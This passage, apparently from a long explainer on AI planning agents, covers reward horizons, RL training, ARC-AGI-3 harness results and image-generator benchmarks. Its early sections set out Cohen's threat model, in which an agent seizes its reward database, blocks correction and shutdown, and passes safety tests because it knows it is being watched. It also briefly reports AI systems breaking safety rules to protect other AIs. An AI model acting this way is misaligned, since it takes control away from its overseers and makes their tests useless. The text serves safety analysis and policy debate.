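The agents at 0.98 and 0.99 face the same options and may be equally intelligent. The first starts collecting at once, while the second spends 50 steps earning nothing to gain a better position. Someone who watched only those steps might think the second agent was broken.

A longer horizon doesn't make every delayed reward worth waiting for. If B has only an 80% chance of working and otherwise yields nothing, γ has to exceed about 0.991 for the agent to choose B, so the agent at 0.99 goes back to A. If the chance is 50% or less, no discount factor below 1 makes B better. A larger reward lowers the γ required. If B is certain to work and yields 10 per step after the wait instead of 2, even an agent at 0.96 will choose it. A developer therefore can't pick a discount factor that rules out long preparation without knowing how much the agent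 stands to gain.

### The incentive to control the reward

Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced system told to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to "take humans out of the loop" if people will at some point withhold that reward and the system could stop them.

A booking agent might earn a point whenever a manager marks a trip as completed in a database. The agent could explain its points as a reward for getting travellers home or as a reward for the database entry itself. As long as the manager makes honest entries, both explanations predict the same rewards. The agent could test which is right by changing an entry itself and seeing whether its score went up.

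Cohen set out the full argument on the podcast, drawing on an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. It depends on these assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming explanations of what it observes, and at testing them.
2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward could bring a high reward.
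4. Experimenting with that source isn't extremely costly.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it secure control.

The booking agent would then try changing an entry, learn that this works, and face a choice like the one between A and B. It could keep earning points by booking trips, or prepare to take over the database and award itself the maximum at every step. Once it had control, it could gain more only by making that control more secure. The manager might correct the entries or switch the agent off, so the agent would have reason to prevent both. Cohen argues that the chance of interruption never reaches zero and that more resources can always reduce it further. He thinks such an agent would probably cause human extinction as a side effect if it could take over human infrastructure.

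The argument depends heavily on the third assumption. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked, and Cohen says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He expects capable reinforcement-learning agents to be different, because an agent that considers every possible source of reward should collect more of it in a complicated world. The argument would fail at this step if a developer could train an agent to care about travellers and to treat the points only as evidence of how those travellers were doing. The fifth assumption fails for any agent that is too weak or too well guarded. Cohen doesn't claim that companies will build agents that meet all five assumptions, and the argument alone isn't evidence of how present agents behave.

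One way to avoid this problem is to shorten the agent's horizon. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the current episode ends. A person inside can talk to it, but pressing the button to leave ends the episode before the door opens. Nothing that happens outside as a result of its advice can therefore affect its reward for that episode. If an episode lasts 80 steps and rewards within it count in full, option A yields a reward of 80 and option B yields 60, so the agent has no reason to choose B.

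Such an agent would be awkward for anything that needs constant contact with the economy, such as booking flights. In a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) listed this kind of myopia, human imitation and pessimism as possible solutions. A pessimistic agent considers several plausible explanations of how the world works and judges each action by the worst result that any of them predicts. In his view, all three seem to make a system less capable, so a company that adopted them would fall behind one that didn't. He therefore thinks countries will have to coordinate.

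### What tests can't settle, and the proposed ban

The obvious way to test whether an agent is safe is to give it an opportunity to escape control and see what it does. If the opportunity is real, a dangerous agent may escape. If it is fake, a sufficiently capable agent may notice, which gives it a reason to behave well because developers will release it only if it passes.

Testing with fake opportunities might work on every agent that fails to recognise them. Cohen imagines hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method is reliable, followed by an agent that recognises the test. We could learn nothing about that agent from the earlier results. An agent that tries to escape from a simulation has still revealed something important, but a pass could come from a safe agent or from a dangerous one that knew it was being watched.

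Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. On the podcast, Cohen explained how regulators might decide which agents are sufficiently capable. They would list the abilities that would let an agent escape control, estimate the computing power and type of training needed to produce them, and prohibit long-term planning agents above that level. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, and he would relax the ban once researchers could reliably show that an agent was safe.

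Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research agrees about the danger but thinks training computation is the wrong measure. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) points out that agents can gain much of their planning ability from computation they do while running, as AlphaZero does when it searches before a move. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models it presumes to have high-impact capabilities. The figure is the same whether the model answers one question or runs inside a program that searches through thousands of plans.

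Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. He says that counting the computation used at run time doesn't solve the problem, because agents can store results, share them or run many copies in parallel. In the simplest version of his limit, regulators would allow T steps once experience had shown that sequences of up to T − 1 steps carry very little risk. This relies on danger growing gradually with the number of steps, but an agent that spends 50 steps preparing might look harmless at step 49.

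In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) also want regulators to measure and control agency directly, and they treat agency as independent of intelligence. If they are right, a developer could in principle make a system much more intelligent without making it more of an agent.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of Cohen's co-authors on the *Science* article, founded LawZero to try to build such a system, which he calls Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into the actions available to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. They want to limit the first two and increase the third. The system's central component is a Predictor, a model that estimates how probable statements are and isn't meant to act or converse.

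The Predictor differs from an ordinary language model in how it treats human writing. A hotel brochure may say that the beach is five minutes away. A language model learns to write sentences like that one. The Predictor would learn that the brochure makes this claim and separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true. It could use the brochure as evidence about hotels and advertising without learning to exaggerate.

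Bengio and Cohen, who co-wrote the *Science* article, disagree about how safe it is to train AI to imitate people. Cohen considers pure imitators fairly safe, because a perfect imitation would do only what a person could do. LawZero's researchers worry that a model trained to imitate people may also imitate human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such drives could explain why some AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this didn't help with the user's task.

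LawZero also objects to training models to please, arguing in *The Case for Scientist AI* that this makes a model sensitive to the consequences of its own answers and that flattery is one result. The Predictor's training is supposed to have a property called consequence invariance, which means it rewards hypotheses for how well they explain the data and never for what happens after someone hears an answer.

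The project advanced in 2026, at least in theory. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported in January that Bengio said he had been "desperate" three years earlier but was now convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. His team then published a formal safety case, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarised in July. Its main result is that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor under stated conditions.

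The argument is that a Predictor could rarely cause serious harm with a single wrong probability. It would have to give misleading answers to many separate questions, all pushing events in the same direction. Such coordinated patterns are rare among the networks that training could start from, and training doesn't reward moving towards them. It also penalises inaccurate answers, which discourages coordinated deception. Bengio had made a similar point in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, arguing that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

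This mathematical argument goes further than the simulator account, which explained why prediction doesn't reward scheming but left open whether scheming might arise by accident. Its value still depends on whether a real training run meets the argument's conditions. Gradient descent doesn't pick a network at random, so the rarity of dangerous predictors is reassuring only if nothing in the data or the training method favours them.

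LawZero doesn't expect the Predictor to replace every agent. Separate code would handle actions such as searches, and a guardrail would withhold answers it classified as too risky. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor could estimate the likely consequences before the patch is installed, but it would still need independent checks and operational controls around it.

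### Predictors that imitate agents

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised two difficulties for this approach: a prediction can influence what it predicts, and a user can ask a predictor of human text what an agent would do.

The influence could become dangerous if a model is trained on the outcomes of its own published forecasts. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 10% chance, customers stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a lower average score on the usual logarithmic penalty (about 0.06, compared with 0.33) because it leaves less uncertainty about the result. The model would therefore do better in training by causing the bank run. The essayist Gwern also warns in *Why Tool AIs Want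 to Be Agent AIs* that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer.

A model trained only on old records can't learn to do this, since its forecasts never affected them. The incentive appears if developers keep retraining the model on events it has helped to cause. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this by having the model forecast as though its answers had no effect. Critics object that this makes forecasts less accurate, because people ask for forecasts to act on them. For example, a model that ignores its own influence may give the wrong number for a bank whose customers hear the forecast and react to it.

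The problem of imitated agents doesn't depend on influence. A user can ask a language model to continue a document that begins "Here is how our most ruthless negotiator would win this contract". The network is still only predicting text, but the text is a plan for achieving an outcome, and someone can carry it out.

One reply is that the plan will be no better than the negotiator's. Cohen argues that a model may need superhuman ability to imitate people perfectly, but then uses that ability only to produce human behaviour. He admits that further training might redirect it towards superhuman results, and he isn't sure how hard that would be. Another reply, from the simulator account, is that an imitated agent lasts only as long as the text supports it, so the negotiator disappears when the scene changes. But a harness can preserve the scene by giving the model the same role and goal at the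 start of every step.

LawZero responds by asking the Predictor what is true instead of what a negotiator would write. LawZero's guarantees concern goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but they don't prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent. A developer could ask it which of ten actions is most likely to raise a company's profits over five years, take that action, and ask again.

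## The case that a generative model can be turned into a planning agent

AI companies now build most of their agents around a language model. People who find this natural see building a generative model as an early step in building a planning agent. They argue that anyone with a good predictor has reasons to let it act, and that a model trained to predict text has already learned much of what an agent needs.

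### Why developers let predictors act

Gwern made the argument about incentives in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Karnofsky had wanted people to decide whether to act on an AI's advice. Gwern replied that this is too slow. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trade, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process. As the program improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay.

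The person's input may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, even ones as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also expects agents to be better at learning. A program that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a hard question should learn more from the same resources. For example, a trial that can stop once the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the data of a fixed-size trial. He also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it can match the tool everywhere and beat it wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough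 data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough to make exploring worthwhile.

The proof concerns the best agent that could exist, and training might not find it. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Someone could also accept his economic argument and still expect most of an AI's intelligence to come from predicting fixed data, with a thin layer of agency on top. But developers have ended up building something close to that. They first train a model to predict, because prediction is an efficient way to learn a great deal, and use reinforcement learning once the model is competent.

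### What a text predictor learns about agents

People usually write for a purpose, so a model that predicts their writing well has to learn something about their beliefs and goals. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its writers believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without identifying the writer of each article.

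The model learned to tell the authors apart anyway. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state early in an article. Andreas then set the model's starting state to the average for one type of author, and 89% of the time it wrote what that type believed. The model had formed an internal record of the author that influenced what it wrote.

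Andreas describes a similar result with real writing. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote praise or complaints, respectively.

Andreas concludes that training on text teaches a model to predict what an agent with given beliefs and goals would write, and that developers can use this ability as a starting point. He doesn't think the encyclopedia model is an agent, since its articles may contradict each other. The full-sized models of 2022 could contradict themselves within a few sentences. One wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she had always made it for them.

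To turn such a model into a planning agent, the developer therefore has to at least choose one character with one set of goals, from the many the model can imitate, and make that character good at achieving those goals.

### From predictor to agent, stage by stage

Pretraining on text comes first and uses by far the most data. It gives the model language, facts and a rough knowledge of how people do things, including how they plan. The resulting "base model" may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because questions are followed by both in its training text.

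After pretraining, training a model to follow instructions makes it respond as a helpful assistant rather than as any of the many authors it learned to imitate. This adds fairly little knowledge, but it makes existing knowledge much easier to use. When OpenAI tested its InstructGPT models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. However, this training teaches the model to imitate good answers or produce answers that people like, and neither guarantees that an answer is correct.

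Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards addresses correctness. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The basic method, called a policy gradient, changes the parameters θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[(r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here x is the problem, y is the whole answer the model wrote, r is its reward and b is the average reward for that problem. J is the expected reward, and E means an average over many attempts. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of writing y again. Training makes y more likely if r − b is positive, meaning y did better than average, and less likely if it is negative.

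Suppose a model tries an equation 16 times and gets it right four times. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, b is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the equation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known open account of this stage in its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model without showing it any worked solutions. The model earned rewards for correct final answers to mathematics problems and for code that passed tests, both checked by programs, and a small additional reward for putting its working in a set format. Its success rate on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its answers also grew much longer during training,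 and it began to check its work and go back to earlier steps, which nobody had specifically rewarded.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek therefore began by training the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples.

This is the first stage at which the model's training depends on whether its output works. It doesn't yet teach the model to deal with a changing world, because nothing happens outside the program while the model solves an equation. Developers can train an agent using the same formula with a longer y, in which the model's own tokens alternate with replies from a browser or a code interpreter. A coding agent may edit dozens of files before any test shows whether the edits work. In the simplest version of this training, a successful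 run makes every choice in it more likely, including the useless ones, so the model needs many runs to learn which choices mattered.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job will eventually exceed that limit. The harness can handle this by dropping the oldest text, or by having the model write a summary and continue from it, which developers call compaction. With a good summary or a file of notes, a booking agent that learns on Tuesday that an airline refuses refunds by telephone could still have that fact on Friday.

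### Whether a planner needs a world model

LeCun's objection to this approach is that language models lack a world model, which in his design is a separate module that predicts the results of actions. But a system may contain a world model without a separate module for it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many things, including video generators, learned simulators and knowledge implicit in an agent's choice of actions.

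Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about this implicit kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n smaller goals, such as fetching a key, opening a door and then switching on a light. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, so an agent with δ = 0 does as well as any agent could.

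The theorem states that anyone who can observe the choices of such an agent can work out the environment's rules from them. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate P̂ recovered from the agent satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, we offer the agent pairs of goals and see which it chooses. For example, a lever might release a ball 30% of the time. We tell the agent to pull it 50 times, aim for either at most k balls or more than k, and signal its choice in advance. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 25. It switches at around 15, which is 30% of 50, so we can estimate the lever's probability from the agent's choices without pulling the lever ourselves. For a perfect agent, the formula allows an error of about 0.09 with goals of depth 51 and about 0.03 with goals of depth 501.

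The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents because they can succeed while knowing much less. Suppose an agent only ever has to achieve an immediate result by choosing one of two levers. It needs to know only which lever is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 30% or 2% and 1%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. Only longer goals require it to track how likely things are, because it has to compare whole sequences.

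The theorem weakens the argument that language models can't plan because they weren't given a world model. Any language-model agent that reliably achieved a wide range of multi-step goals would have to contain one, however it was trained. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see the whole state, which is usual outside a laboratory.

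But the theorem doesn't show that any language model has reached this point. It applies only to agents that are already competent at every goal up to some depth, and whether language models are is in dispute. A chatbot that answers one prompt and stops resembles the short-sighted agent, for which the theorem gives no useful result. The theorem also shows only that the information is present, not how the agent chooses its actions. The agent might explicitly simulate the future, or it might have habits so well fitted to its surroundings that an observer could reconstruct the rules from them.

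### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model could already do, the finished agent's ability comes mostly from predicting text. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for something close to this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning the same problems, many of them in mathematics and programming, and let each model try every problem many times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts.

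The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and frequently overtook them when given enough attempts, often tens or hundreds. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves an easier problem 20% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. On a single attempt, the base model averages 11% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the easier one.

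Yue and colleagues found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Training made good reasoning more frequent, but the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed as training continued. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

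This fits the policy-gradient formula, which can only reward answers that the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 has only about a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer. If it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, there will practically never be a correct answer to reward during training.

Several groups have challenged the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of tries. When they counted only attempts that another language model judged to have correct reasoning as well as the right answer, the trained model stayed ahead on competition mathematics even with many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. It then solved some kinds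 of puzzle that its base model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of training matters too. A curriculum starts with problems the model sometimes solves and moves to harder ones as it improves, so the model begins to occasionally solve problems it could not solve before.

The experiments by Yue and colleagues are good evidence about the training methods and fairly small open models they tested, but "the base model could already do it" becomes less meaningful as tasks get longer. A language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost anything. A solution that turns up once in 250 attempts is plausibly an ability the model already has. But if a job needs 50 correct decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right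 half the time, it will finish about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the success rate per decision to 98%, the agent will finish about 36% of the time. Nobody could have used the base model for this job, even if training only made existing behaviour more frequent.

Making many attempts also helps only if something can pick out the good one. A program can test 256 versions of some code and keep the one that works. A booking agent can't test its plans this way, because it would have to buy each set of flights to find out whether it gets the traveller home.

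### How much belongs to the harness?

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026 by Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has become the main test of this question. In its predecessors, a system saw a few solved puzzles and had to solve another. In ARC-AGI-3, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes it, the agent sees one or more coloured grids of 64 × 64 cells and a list of available inputs, such as directions or clicks. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the inputs do or how to complete a level, so it has to work these out by trying things. In one game, for example, it has to discover that small patterned tiles specify which of the neighbouring tiles must match a certain colour.

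The public set has 25 games, each with six to ten levels. ARC Prize uses a separate "semi-private" set for official scores. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time, and later levels count for more. An agent that finishes levels by trying every input therefore scores badly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test in July 2026, although it had done well at commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning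 and replaced this cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it used a standard setup without any company's special settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for OpenAI's next flagship model with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction, the best score was 99.9%.

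Other groups also gave models a method for playing. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the harness prompts the model to write a program that predicts the result of each action, compare its predictions with what happens, and correct the program after every mismatch. Once the program is reliable, the agent can use it to search for a good sequence of moves, as AlphaZero does with the rules of chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% with this harness.

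| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, with compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nvidia's | Public | 85.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

These figures come close to testing Marcus's claim that recent progress is due mostly to tools. The newer model scores much higher when neither model has special help, so much of the improvement is in the model. But the older model with Nvidia's harness outscores the newer one with the Standard harness, so the harness matters a lot too. The comparison is imperfect because the groups used different sets of games, and the public ones seem to be easier.

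Memory also seems to partly substitute for extra reasoning. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the reasoning setting at "none". Both harnesses used the same model without a code interpreter, so the gap shows how much this model depends on keeping its earlier work.

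It is harder to tell which parts of the more elaborate harnesses help. *Schema* (2026), another system in which the model builds and tests a program of the game, raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2% across four configurations. With two of the strongest models, it won all 25 games, while the same models won 14 and 15 in ordinary coding harnesses that could also run code and keep notes, so access to a computer doesn't explain the whole gain. But *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that systems like these differ in their prompts, memory, planning and much else, so comparing their final scores doesn't isolate the effect of any one part.

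Models are also starting to build parts of the harness themselves, which human engineers did for earlier models. Astra invented a compact notation for the games to record where objects were and which moves should come next. In a harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against the screen. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 when agents revise parts of their own harness, such as their stored memory, tools and skills.

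By November 2026 models from several companies had nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%, because the list gives one figure per model and its 99.95% for the GPT-6 family is far above Astra's score with the Standard harness.

Weaker models show that a model that answers well doesn't automatically act well. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier test with fixed puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 had a similar gap in July, scoring 92.5% and 7.78%, and then improved greatly with a better harness. A better harness might do the same for Inkling, or Inkling might lack something that only more training can supply.

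The strongest results satisfy much of what Chollet asked for in 2019. Astra played unfamiliar games, worked out their rules and, with the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Some of its runs lasted for hundreds of moves. This is hard to describe as retrieving a plan from memory, although training on similar puzzles may have helped. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small, their rules never change and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An agent that learns such a game perfectly can follow its plan to the end, but a booking agent's correct plan can fail when a flight is cancelled.

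## What image and video generators can and cannot do

Image and video generators learn from pictures of the world, and they may learn how it works or only how it looks. The difference matters for planning because an agent putting down a glass needs to predict whether it will fall, while a picture of a falling glass only needs a convincing splash. LeCun hopes machines can learn to make such predictions largely by watching, so what today's video models have learned is also relevant to his proposal.

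### Why early image models got simple requests wrong

The text-to-image models of 2022 and 2023 could produce a beautiful sunset but often got easily checked details wrong. Given the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere", a model might swap the colours or put the red on the background. A request for four cats could produce five. The prompt "a room with no elephant" often produced a room with an elephant, and shop signs had made-up letters.

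Some of these failures began in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the vectors that guide the denoising. Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, used an encoder from CLIP, which had learned to match images with their captions. CLIP can usually do this from the objects and colours a caption mentions. It seldom has to distinguish a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere, because few of the captions it chooses between differ only in this way. Its vectors may therefore contain little information about which colour belongs to which object. The encoder also receives tokens instead of letters, so it has no direct information about spelling.

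*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) found some evidence that the encoder mattered. The first generation of Stable Diffusion came in five versions, each trained for longer than the last, but scores on the test hardly rose after the second. The next generation, which had a larger encoder trained on different data, scored 51%, up from 43%.

Other failures come from the training captions. People who caption photographs rarely count the objects, say which one is on the left or mention what is missing. A caption with the word "elephant" nearly always accompanies a picture of an elephant, so a model has little chance to learn what "no elephant" means. In 2023, OpenAI addressed sparse captions by training DALL-E 3 mostly on detailed ones written by another model.

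The denoising process also causes errors. All regions of the picture take shape together, without any count of the objects, so too many regions can turn into cats. Colours can also end up on the wrong object if the region that is becoming the sphere draws on the vector for "red". Lettering suffers because latent diffusion works on a compressed picture, in which a thin stroke takes up very little space. A small error that would go unnoticed in a tree can make a word unreadable.

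### How GenEval scores a picture

GenEval was designed to measure such failures automatically. For the prompt "a photo of a red apple and a green chair", an object detector looks for an apple and a chair in the generated picture and outlines any it finds. To check colours, the program cuts out each object, replaces its background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose the best description from a list such as "a photo of a red apple" and "a photo of a blue apple". It checks counts by comparing the number of outlines with the number in the prompt, and positions by comparing the centres of the two objects. A picture passes only if every requested element is right.

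Ghosh and colleagues used 553 prompts and generated four pictures for each. The program agreed with human judges on 83% of the pictures they checked, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. These were the scores in 2023:

| Task | Photo search | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | IF-XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One object | 89% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Two objects | 22% | 38% | 74% | 74% |
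| Two to four of one object | 37% | 35% | 39% | 66% |
| One object in a given colour | 62% | 76% | 85% | 81% |
| Two objects in a given position | 3% | 4% | 15% | 13% |
| Two objects in two colours | 0% | 6% | 23% | 35% |
| Average | 35% | 43% | 55% | 61% |

The "photo search" column comes from a program that looked for the best match in a huge collection of web images instead of generating an image. It never found a correct picture of two objects in two given colours, whereas IF-XL, a model from the DeepFloyd group, drew one about a third of the time. The search relied on CLIP and may have missed some suitable photographs, but IF-XL still seems to have combined things it had learned separately rather than just retrieving the nearest picture.

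### Which failures remain

The original GenEval has since become too easy for leading models, although its automatic scores did not show this. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports over 23,000 human judgements of pictures by eight models. People judged 42.5% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures correct and 93.1% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The automatic score for the Google model was only 75.4%. With longer, rewritten prompts, people judged 96.7% of its pictures correct.

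GenEval's automatic detector makes mistakes on unusual pictures. *Echo-4o* (2025) gives the example of a green hot dog, which the detector often fails to recognise even when the picture is right. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct.

A current model can usually draw two objects in the right colours, or three of the same thing. Longer requests are harder. Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 new prompts, each with three to ten details. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the two animals and the jumping. The best model they tested, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the details right, but it got every detail right in only 35.8% of the prompts.

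Compounding errors explain most of the gap between accuracy on single details and accuracy on whole prompts. If a model gets each detail right 85.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every detail right in about 62% of prompts with three details and 20% of prompts with ten, or 38% across the whole test. But the four strongest models averaged close to zero on the most complicated prompts, so adding details probably also makes each one harder to get right. Counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing" were the hardest. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but got their relative positions right only 60% of the time.

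*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer models on 801 prompts chosen to be very difficult. One prompt is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. To score the result, a program draws a line through the needle and an outline around the sun, uses a vision-language model to check that both are in the right place, and calculates whether the line meets the outline. This scoring agreed with people on 95.3% of the questions they checked.

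Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the dedicated image models on Hu and colleagues' test, but it satisfied every requirement on only 23.9% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 in 2025. These figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because Hu and colleagues looked for prompts that would cause failures. They mention that GPT-Image-2 scored 10.2% on their test but had scored 74.6% on GenExam, which has tasks from subjects such as history and biology.

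Many video models also still handle negation in prompts poorly. For this reason, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) rewrote a set of video prompts entirely in positive terms. It notes that some model providers tell users to avoid negation.

### What changes when a language model reasons first

One GenOlympiad prompt calls for 23 dice that add up to 131. An image model has to work out suitable numbers as well as draw the dice. A language model can work out the numbers first and rewrite the prompt to specify 16 dice showing six and seven showing five, so that the image model only has to draw them.

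Hu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. They also had GPT-6 Astra produce pictures with no image model at all, by writing a web page whose code draws the scene. The figures show how often each system met every requirement, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as an older comparison:

| Ability | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra using code |
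| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lettering | 0.0% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| Quantity and precision | 1.6% | 17.1% | 13.2% | 24.3% | 40.8% |
| Space and perspective | 1.5% | 11.2% | 18.4% | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Physical consistency | 1.5% | 13.1% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Unstated calculations | 0.0% | 38.1% | 6.5% | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| All nine abilities | 1.3% | 23.9% | 14.9% | 33.0% | 40.5% |

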